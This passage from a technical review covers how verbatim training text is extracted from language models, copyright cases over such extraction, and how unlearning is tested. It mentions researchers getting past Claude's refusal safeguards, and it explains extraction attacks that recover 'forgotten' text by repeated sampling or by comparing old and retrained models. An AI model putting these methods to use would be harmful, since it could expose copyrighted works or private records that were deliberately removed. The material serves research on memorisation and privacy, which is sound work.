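A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3 per cent of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. GPT-4.1 had a recall of exactly zero for *A Game of Thrones*. It did write scenes with the same characters and similar events, which may matter in a copyright case but do not count as extraction.

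As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the products continued its opening closely enough for the researchers to proceed with the extraction. One book is a small control group, and a conformal test would need many more. But general skill at prediction is a poor explanation for reproducing passages of several thousand words, so the conclusion depends less on the control than it would for short suffixes.

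Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some systems in December. Newer models have superseded all four, so the results do not show what current products would reproduce.

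### One regurgitation in 800,000 conversations

Ahmed and colleagues measured what a determined user can obtain, whereas OpenAI, in its defence against the *New York Times* and other news publishers, emphasises what ordinary users receive. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, or about one per 833,000 conversations.

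According to the same brief, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent, and the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. Going by these figures, the two sides roughly agree on how often verbatim text appears in the logs. They disagree about whether the logs are representative and how much the rate matters.

The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The table combines figures from OpenAI's two briefs, one for the news cases and one for the book cases. The 0.000015 per cent and the 28,000 are calculated from the other numbers.

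| What the experts counted | Cases | Out of | Rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim news text in user chats | 24 | 20 million conversations | 0.00012 |
| Book text in user chats | 14 | 20 million conversations | 0.00007 |
| The same 14 cases | 14 | 95 million outputs | 0.000015 |
| Book text in user chats, authors' count | 31 | 108 million conversations | 0.00003 |
| Book text after targeted prompts | about 28,000 | 5.3 million prompts | 0.53 |
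| Articles partly reproduced in the publishers' tests | – | three publisher groups' articles | under 2.6 |

Conversations contain nearly five outputs on average, so the same 14 cases give a rate per output that is about a fifth of the rate per conversation. Neither rate accounts for what people asked about. Most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with news, so they gave the model no occasion to reproduce an article.

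A more informative denominator would be the number of conversations in which regurgitation could reasonably have happened. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cites the publishers' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the sample would contain relevant information. If that refers to conversations, it means 200 to 1,200 of them, and if all 24 cases are in that group, the rate is between 2 and 12 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the publishers made the estimate before they received the sample and "relevant" covers more than requests for an article's text. Still, the same 24 cases can give rates that differ by a factor of up to 100,000, depending on the denominator.

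The total number of conversations with verbatim text from these publishers depends on how much people use the product. At 0.00012 per cent, there would be about 12,000 in ten billion conversations.

The publishers' experts deliberately tried to extract articles, using more than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models. They partly reproduced fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles and recovered, on average, less than 4.4 per cent of each of those. If the articles are of similar length, that is about 0.1 per cent of the text. But the *Times*'s claim alone covers 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, and 2.6 per cent of that would be about 157,000 articles.

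OpenAI's expert also submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the true rate for such prompts would be below about 1 in 23,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because that limit is 37 times the rate in the conversation logs.

### The dispute over the sample

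Because there are only 24 cases, sampling error alone could put the true rate in the logs anywhere from about 0.00008 to 0.00018 per cent. Bias in the sample is a bigger concern. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and replaced about a tenth of those selected for the sample. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

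The replacements alone would probably not change the measured rate much. For the true rate to be ten times the measured one, the two million missing conversations would have to contain regurgitated text about 90 times as often as the rest. The deleted conversations are harder to assess, because people who delete their chats, or use a mode that does not keep them, may use the product differently.

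The publishers also allege that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages. This matters for their copyright claims, but less for memorisation, because a model that repeats an article it has just retrieved is copying from its context.

The output filter also complicates the rate, because logs recorded while it is running measure the product with its safeguards, not what the model would output without them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. Outsiders cannot yet judge the authors' side of the argument either, because the public version of the Authors Guild's brief (2026) blacks out nearly all of the section on what users received. The brief does quote an OpenAI presentation saying that the training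 objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text.

### What courts have made of extraction

Early in a lawsuit, examples of infringing outputs can be enough for a copyright claim to proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein found it plausible that users had infringed the publishers' copyright, partly because the publishers gave many examples of allegedly infringing outputs. The publishers did not have to show how often this happened.

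Rates and amounts matter more at the next stage, when the court considers fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI argues that training is fair use partly because its models reproduce so little of the text. It cites the Google Books case, in which the court accepted a search service even though users could piece together up to 16 per cent of a book. It also cites *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which the authors' experts could get no more than 50 words of their books from Meta's models. However, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B, another Meta model, reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short prompt. The book and method were different, but the result shows how much a court's understanding of a model can depend on the test one side ran.

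A low average rate does not determine whether a particular output infringes copyright. OpenAI accepts that such a claim would need its own analysis, but argues that the court can rule on training without it. The publishers are waiting for a decision on their sanctions motion before they seek judgment on ChatGPT's outputs. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the parties were still awaiting a ruling on fair use at the start of November.

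### Is the model itself a copy?

Courts in Europe have gone further and considered whether the weights contain a copy of the work. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. Simple prompts had been enough to obtain them. The court also found that the model contained a copy of the lyrics. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

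An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that American courts have rejected the argument that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it trained on, but have not yet decided whether memorised text makes the model a copy.

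Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They reason that weights store statistical relationships, which may or may not produce the text on a given attempt, and that there is little statutory text or case law on copies of that kind. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

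Cooper had earlier taken a broader view with Grimmelmann, arguing that a model is, in copyright law's sense, a copy of any training text that someone can reconstruct from it by any means. The two positions are compatible, since Lemley and Cooper are mainly predicting what courts will do, but they differ on text that is hard to extract. Under the broader view, it doesn't matter that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to continue *Harry Potter* until researchers bypassed its safeguards, because the text was in the weights all along. Under the functional approach, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like the easier case for a rights holder because it began to continue the book on request, even though Claude reproduced more of it.

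A functional test also needs a definition of "straightforward". Less than a fifth of the text that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised from *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within Cooper and colleagues' limit of 100,000 queries per passage. A court that allowed only a few queries would find less. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the weights or the finished product, because an output filter can make extraction much harder without changing the weights.

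## Prefix tests of unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove chosen passages, called the forget set, from a model's weights, whereas output filters leave memorised text in place. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask to have their personal data erased, and retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive.

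A prefix test checks whether unlearning worked by prompting the changed model with the start of a removed passage and seeing what follows. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) made GPT-Neo models forget 200-token passages from Google's extraction challenge, 32 at a time, and then tried to extract them again. They estimate that unlearning took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining.

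### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent reverses training by adjusting the weights so that each token of a forget-set passage becomes less probable. The method has no natural stopping point, because a passage's log-probability can fall without limit. A model trained this way for too long loses its other abilities.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, usually shortened to NPO, that slows down as it succeeds. It minimises the average over the forget set of

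(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in several studies. The derivative of this loss with respect to the passage's log-probability is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), compared with a constant 1 for gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. Once the passage has become ten billion times less probable, r^β is 0.1 and NPO pushes only 0.18 times as hard. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) credits this weighting with helping to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. Researchers often combine either method with ordinary training on text the model should keep (the retain set), or with a penalty for changing its predictions on that text.

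Representation misdirection changes a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, activations for forget-set text move towards a fixed random direction while those for other text stay near their original values. Later layers can extract little useful information from the scrambled activations, so the model's output on forget-set text degrades.

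### Scoring partial matches

Under exact matching, an output that differs by a single token doesn't count as a match, which can make unlearning look more successful than it is. Researchers therefore also use scores that give credit for partial matches.

The extraction likelihood of Jang and colleagues tries many prefix lengths. For a passage of T tokens,

ELₙ = [Oₙ(1) + Oₙ(2) + … + Oₙ(T − n)] / (T − n)

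Here the model continues the passage greedily from its first t − 1 tokens, and Oₙ(t) is the share of n-token sequences in its output that also occur in the rest of the passage. The researchers used n = 10. They also measured memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text that precedes them.

Later benchmarks use ROUGE-L, a score from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words,

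recall = L / (words in the true text)

F1 = 2L / (words in the true text + words in the output)

Suppose the true continuation is "the meeting is on Friday at noon". The table shows scores for four outputs, with each word counted as a token and n = 2 for the overlap.

| Output | Overlap, n = 2 | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the meeting is on Friday at noon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
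| the meeting is at noon | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| the train is late at night | 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| running running running | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third output is about an unrelated subject, but its F1 is 0.46 because it shares "the", "is" and "at" with the true text. Longer passages usually overlap less by chance, but a working model rarely gets a ROUGE-L score of zero.

Jang and colleagues counted passages as forgotten once both scores were no higher than their averages on 10,000 unseen passages from the Pile. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The dialogue score is an average over four conversation benchmarks.

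| GPT-Neo model | EL₁₀ before (%) | EL₁₀ after (%) | EL₁₀ on unseen text (%) | Dialogue score before | Dialogue score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 30.9 | 1.0 | 4.99 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 | 1.9 | 5.68 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 | 1.6 | 5.53 | 11.5 | 11.1 |

All three models ended well below the level for unseen text. One printed example suggests why. Given the first 100 tokens of a list of HarperCollins addresses, the unlearned 1.3-billion-parameter model copied part of the next address, then produced advice about "levels" and repeated the word "Publishers". A model that had never seen the page would probably have invented a plausible address.

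The right amount of unlearning also varies with the text. Ten passes of gradient ascent cut the extraction likelihood from 77.3 per cent to zero for Enron emails but only from 60.4 to 12.1 per cent for legal text, so ten were too many for the emails and too few for the legal text. The unseen passages also were not matched controls, because they came from the Pile as a whole, while Google had picked the challenge passages for being easy to extract.

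### What TOFU and MUSE contain

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of unknown training data by using invented data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

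TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall on greedy answers, which is a weak measure of knowledge because the correct answers repeat much of the question. The correct answer to one question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that puts "Romance" instead gets the only informative part wrong and still has a recall of 0.8. Before any training on TOFU's data, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 and Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored 0.44.

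TOFU therefore has a second measure, the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and a high value means the test found no clear difference. None of the four original methods scored above 0.05 with two authors to forget. Some did when there were more authors to forget, but only by making the model unusable.

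A high forget quality can also come from too little data. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a value of 0.99 for the two-author task, which has only 40 questions.

MUSE is closer to a copyright dispute. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one forget set from BBC news articles and another from the Harry Potter books. The retain sets are other BBC articles and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The benchmark's verbatim-memorisation score, VerbMem, gives the model the start of each forget-set passage and compares its output with the true continuation:

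VerbMem = average ROUGE-L F1 over the forget set

Other parts of MUSE test whether the model can answer questions about the removed text, whether it retains what it learned from the retain set, whether membership inference can detect the removal, and how well a method handles large or repeated removal requests.

### The retrained model as the standard

The target for VerbMem should be the score of a model retrained without the forget set, rather than zero. A model that has never trained on a passage still guesses some of its words correctly, and it may have learned others from quotations or near-duplicates elsewhere, as in the deletion experiment described earlier. The retrained model has the same general ability as the unlearned model and the same remaining data, so its score includes both effects.

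Benchmarks can include a retrained model as a reference because they add the forget set by fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the same base model again on the retain set alone. Text that a model absorbed during its original training may be harder to remove cleanly, and nobody can easily compare the result with a model that never saw the text.

The table shows some of Shi and colleagues' results. Retained knowledge is the model's score on questions about the retain set. The AUROC column, calculated from the paper's privacy scores, shows how well a membership test separates the removed articles from unseen ones. Values near 0 reveal the forget set as clearly as values near 100.

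| Model | VerbMem, news | Retained knowledge, news | AUROC, news (%) | VerbMem, books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 55.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 55.0 | 47 | 14.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 4.9 | 27.3 | 98 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 1.2 | 40.5 | 97 | 0 |
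| NPO, penalty for other changes | 26.9 | 45.4 | 2 | 17.0 |

Before unlearning, the model predicted the removed articles better than unseen articles in almost every pair. After gradient ascent with training on the retain set, it predicted the removed articles worse in about 98 of 100 pairs. Someone with a list of candidate articles could therefore pick out the removed ones nearly as well as before, by looking for text that the model predicts unusually badly. If the forget set consisted of patients' records, this would reveal whose records the developer had removed.

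Plain gradient ascent comes close to 50 per cent, but its retained knowledge is zero. It probably ruined the model's predictions for all text, so the removed articles no longer stood out. The AUROC figures are also somewhat noisy. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying membership test can vary a lot between samples, which matters more for the 58 per cent figure than for the 98 per cent one.

Shi and colleagues warn about this kind of over-unlearning in their privacy test, but they praise methods that go below the reference on VerbMem. Both *EvoMU* and *GROM* (2026) describe a lower VerbMem as simply better. Distance from the reference in either direction would be a better measure. It should allow for some variation because two retrained models can assign different probabilities to the forget set just because their random seeds differ, as Maini and colleagues point out.

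### Retraining while an old copy survives

A perfect match with the reference protects the removed text only if nobody can compare the new model with the old one. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested such a comparison in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They fine-tuned a model on a full dataset, then made a second version from the same base model, leaving out a tenth of the data. The tester had both versions and the first part of each removed passage.

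The comparison works much like membership decoding, with the retrained model as the reference. The retrained model is an almost ideal reference because it has nearly the same general knowledge as the older model but was not trained on the removed passages. For example, if a word's probability falls from 0.30 in the older model to 0.02 in the retrained one, the word probably comes from the removed text. The method favours such words and excludes those to which the older model gave a very low probability.

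The table gives the percentage of removed passages that each approach recovered. A passage counts as recovered if its ROUGE-L recall is 1, meaning the output contains every word of the true text in order.

| Data | Model | Retrained model alone | Older model alone | Both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
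| | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

WMDP is a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, but these passages come from its collection of general biology papers. In a further test on 100 invented medical records, extraction using the older model alone recovered 14 records, while using both models together recovered 21.

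Retraining worked in the narrow sense that the new model alone recovered almost nothing. With Llama 2 on the news articles, most of the leak came from the older model, and access to the retrained one added 5.4 percentage points. Comparing the two models helps most when the older one has memorised the text only partly. On Phi-1.5, the gain shrank as the number of training passes grew, because the older model could reproduce more by itself.

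How realistic the threat is depends on how the developer released the model. If the weights were downloadable, anyone can keep an old copy, and the developer cannot recall it. For a commercial service, the tester would need to have saved token probabilities for the right prompts before the removal, and many services no longer provide them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also set the strength of the comparison separately for each model, using experiments in which they could check the answers, so an outsider might do worse.

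In practice, a new release usually differs from the old one in more than the removed data. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text as had been removed reduced success only slightly. Adding enough random noise to the training updates removed most of the advantage but badly damaged the model. Approximate unlearning also leaked less than retraining because damage to the new model made the comparison less informative. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, gradient ascent and NPO variants allowed recovery of 7.3 to 9.0 per cent of passages, against 12.0 per cent after retraining.

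### Reading a result of zero

Extraction tests on a changed model often find nothing. How much that result means depends on how many passages were tested and how the unchanged model does on them. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026), for example, describes a method that leaves the weights alone and edits activations during generation, but only where a detector finds signs of recall. On Pythia 2.8B, the method cut the share of test passages that the model reproduced from 52.9 to 6.9 per cent, while perplexity on other text rose from 21.8 to 28.3.

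In a separate test, the researchers gave a model the first half of each of 145 passages and made eight attempts at each. With steering, no attempt reproduced the rest exactly. If the true success rate per passage were q, the chance of 145 failures in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁴⁵. Setting this to 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off for a two-sided 95 per cent interval, gives

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/145) ≈ 2.5 per cent

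So the result is compatible with extraction from one passage in 40. Attempts on the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be wrong to treat the eight attempts as separate trials, which would give a limit of 0.3 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,700 passages without a success.

The unmodified model also scored zero, so exact matching could not have shown any benefit from steering on these passages. The other measures are more informative:

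| Measure | Unmodified | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact reproduction (%) | 0 | 0 |
| At least 80% token overlap (%) | 2.07 | 0 |
| At least 50% token overlap (%) | 54.48 | 0 |
| Average token overlap | 0.447 | 0.139 |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.640 | 0.379 |

The difference in the second row is only three passages against none and could easily be chance, but the difference in the third row, 79 against none, is too large to be chance. We can't tell whether the remaining ROUGE-L of 0.379 reflects memorisation or ordinary guessing without a score from a model that never saw the passages.

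Exact matches can also disappear because the model paraphrases instead. In another experiment on Pythia 2.8B, weak steering reduced exact reproduction from 53.5 to 24.8 per cent of passages, while the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent.

A score of zero on one set of passages also does not carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on invented customer records and then prompted it to reproduce them. When each record had occurred three times in training, strong steering cut full extraction from 77 to 1 per cent, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 61 to 22 per cent. When each record had occurred eight times, the same strength of steering still left 84 per cent of the records extractable.

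## Sampling from unlearned models

TOFU and MUSE score an unlearned model mainly on its greedy output, so they miss any answer that the model ranks second. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, looked for such answers in a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword the question asked for. The model appeared to have forgotten the subject under greedy decoding, but when they sampled answers, they could not rule out a leak rate above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions.

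### Bounds on the leak rate

For a fixed suffix, one pass over the true text gives the exact extraction probability. But a correct answer to a question can take many forms, so the tester has to sample answers and score each one. A small sample can miss a rare leak. Scholten and colleagues therefore calculate upper bounds on leakage, usually from 1,024 samples per question.

The simplest bound applies when each answer either leaks or does not. It is the highest leak rate at which so few leaks would still turn up at least 1 per cent of the time. If none of n samples leaks, the bound is

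1 − 0.01^(1/n)

or 0.45 per cent for 1,024 samples. A bound of 10 per cent corresponds to about 80 leaks in 1,024 samples, or 8 per cent, so the Harry Potter result does not depend much on the safety margin.

Another bound handles graded scores such as ROUGE-L. It limits the chance that the next answer scores above some level x:

share of samples above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With α = 0.01 and 1,024 samples, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, even if no sample scores above x. The margin is this large because the bound has to hold for every x at once. Reducing it to one point takes about 23,000 samples. If each sample is only classified as a leak or not, 459 samples without a leak are enough to bound the leak rate below 1 per cent.

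The remaining two bounds limit the average and standard deviation of the scores. For quick checks during development, Scholten and colleagues add twice the standard deviation to the average. If two models both averaged 0.2, the one whose answers never varied would get 0.2, and the one with a standard deviation of 0.15 would get 0.5.

On one TOFU question, pairs of unlearning methods had the same greedy score but very different spreads of sampled scores. For gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, the average sampled score was close to the greedy score. The greedy score therefore reflected how much the typical answer revealed, but it missed occasional answers that revealed much more.

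### Making the answers less varied

Scholten and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which bring sampled output closer to greedy output. The first adds the entropy of the model's next-token predictions to the training objective:

loss = unlearning loss + λ_f × entropy on forget set + λ_r × entropy on retain set

The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which preserves variety elsewhere. The second remedy sets the temperature to zero whenever the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the answer, is above 0.9.

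With NPO as the unlearning loss, the spread of scores on forget-set questions approached zero as λ_f increased. TOFU's measure of general usefulness fell from about 0.50 to between 0.47 and 0.49 at the strongest setting. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is safe only if that answer is harmless. The temperature rule also works only where the provider controls decoding, since anyone with the weights can ignore it.

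### The most revealing of k answers

A user who asks the same question many times needs only one good answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

For a yes-or-no score, this is the chance of at least one leak in k attempts, the same quantity as in the formula for attempts on Pythia. To estimate it, the tester generates n answers, counts the c that leak, and works out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains a leak:

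1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 2 of 10 answers leak and k is 5. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 miss both leaks, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. This method is right on average. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula for attempts would instead give 0.67, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

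For graded scores, the estimate is the average of the highest score in each group of k scores. With scores of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and k = 2, the highest scores in the six pairs average 0.7, while the four scores average 0.425.

Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers per question and reported leak@k for k up to 128. When they repeated one TOFU measurement 25 times with different random seeds, leak@128 had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. That figure measures variation from random sampling but not from the choice of questions.

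### How one token releases the rest

The answer to one MUSE question, about the cost of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, is £45.50. Of 500 samples from an unlearned model, the researchers analysed two that gave this price. After the pound sign, the model assigned the correct first digit a probability of only 0.18. The probabilities rose after it sampled that digit, reaching 0.64 after "£45" and 0.86 near the end.

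Greedy decoding never produces the first digit of the answer if another token is more probable there. Sampling occasionally does, and the rest of the answer is then likely to follow, because unlearning has lowered the probability of the start more than that of the rest. However, part of the rise in probability after the first digit is unrelated to memorization. Prices often end in 50 pence, so any model would give a high probability to a final 0 after "£45.5".

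This also helps explain why top-p had more effect than temperature in the experiments. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding at any temperature. Suppose the first token of the secret has probability 0.3, a harmless alternative has 0.7, and everything after the first token is certain. At temperature 1 with top-p 0.2, the sampler keeps only the alternative, so the secret never leaks. At temperature 0.2 without truncation, the secret's first token still has probability 0.014, which gives an 84 per cent chance of a leak in 128 samples.

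### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

For TOFU, the researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and the 400 questions about 20 invented authors. They used a separate language model to check whether each answer implied the correct one, because ROUGE-L would have scored wrong answers too highly.

The table shows leakage in per cent, at temperature 1 without truncation. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two objectives. LoUK is another recent method. The last column shows the average score on questions the model should still answer.

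| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 | 36.4 |
| NPO with entropy term | 25.2 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 76.4 | 37.7 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| LoUK | – | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 | 37.7 |
| RULE with GradDiff | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7 |
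| Retrained reference | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 38.2 |

A single sampled answer leaks about as often as the greedy one, so the steep rise in the table comes from repeated attempts. For NPO, the average changes little because two opposite changes roughly offset each other. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7 per cent of samples, while questions that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4 per cent.

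Sampling changes how much the methods leak much more than it changes their ranking. From the model before unlearning down to BLUR-NPO, the ranking at k = 128 is the same as under greedy decoding. There are exceptions at large k, such as LoUK, which leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO with one answer but more with 128. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), reports that representation misdirection had a lower greedy score than NPO on TOFU (17.4 against 18.6) but a leak@64 of 96.7 per cent, higher than the 84.3 per cent before unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so more varied guesses or errors by the judging model may explain part of the 96.7 per cent.

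The entropy term did not help here, but the test was unfair because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained that version with a tenth of the learning rate they used for plain NPO. It may have unlearned less, as its higher score under greedy decoding also suggests.

On TOFU, leakage barely rose with the number of samples, k, when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. Without truncation, it rose even at temperature 0.2. For example, the model unlearned with NPO was asked to name an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930. At temperature 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan", with top-p at 0.2, and the correct name, "Moshe Ben-David", without truncation.

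On MUSE's news questions, both settings affected leakage, and top-p again had the larger effect. The leakage score was ROUGE-L recall, which suits these questions because the correct answers are only keywords. Sampling 128 answers instead of one raised leakage from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the model before unlearning.

WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions with four options. This makes leak@k hard to interpret, because a model that picks options at random has a 90 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in 8 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 16. The model unlearned with representation misdirection scored higher as k grew, but random guessing could also produce that rise. The model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 per cent for every k, about what a single random guess would score. When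 the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94 per cent of the time.

Free-form answers are better evidence, since a model can rarely explain a biological mechanism by luck. When a language model judged the answers, misdirection showed almost no leakage at temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.2, but at temperature 1 without truncation, leakage clearly increased with k. NPO showed no leakage, but much of its output was gibberish.

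### Training on the model's own leaks

RULE, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, looks for leaks during unlearning and trains against them. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an existing method, such as GradDiff.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Add the leaking answers to the forget set, and the correct retain-set answers to the retain set.
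4. Unlearn again for five passes, then repeat from step 2, for three rounds in all.

Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of one fixed wording, so the model can still produce a paraphrase. RULE finds the paraphrases that the model produces. On TOFU, leak@128 was 4.1 per cent with RULE, compared with 83.5 per cent with plain GradDiff, and RULE had the best retained score in the table. The process took about two hours.

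On TOFU, however, the researchers tested RULE on the same 400 questions used to train it, and the same judging model selected the leaks and scored the result. MUSE is a stricter test because GPT-4o wrote separate training questions from the news articles. On MUSE, RULE started from the BLUR-NPO model and lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68. With a single answer, leakage rose slightly from 0.12 to 0.15, and the retained score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. Most of the success on TOFU may therefore not carry over to questions outside the training set.

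### What the retrained reference gets right

The last row of the TOFU table weakens the claim that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place. The retrained reference was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it answered 62.2 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. NPO's 74.5 per cent is only 12.3 points higher. By this measure, NPO closed about half the gap between the original model and the reference, and GradDiff closed about a fifth.

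Some of the reference's successes are guesses. One MUSE question asks which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland (669). The reference's greedy answer was a meaningless string of codes, but one of its 64 samples gave the right number. A model choosing at random among ten numbers close to 666, including 669, would have a 99.9 per cent chance of giving the right one at least once in 64 samples.

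The reference model also generated the claims that hackers had stolen more than 100 gigabytes of data and that Vodafone would cut 11,000 jobs. The 100-gigabyte figure is a round number, so it is easier to guess than the number of job cuts. Shi and colleagues divided the BBC articles at random, so another article about the job cuts may have stayed in the retain set. They found that even with greedy decoding, the reference model scored 33.1 on questions about the removed news, compared with 63.9 for the model before unlearning.

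Errors by the judging model also add to the total. If it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of answers, a model with none of the information has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false leak in 128 attempts. Comparing with the reference model corrects for much of this error if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models.

Guessing does not explain all the leakage. NPO named Moshe Ben-David when asked about the author from Tel Aviv, but the reference never did in 128 attempts. For another invented author, both NPO and BLUR-NPO produced the correct field, leadership, while even the reference's most revealing answer was psychology. BLUR-NPO can therefore leak more than the reference on a particular question, even though it leaks less on average.

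### A fair comparison with the reference

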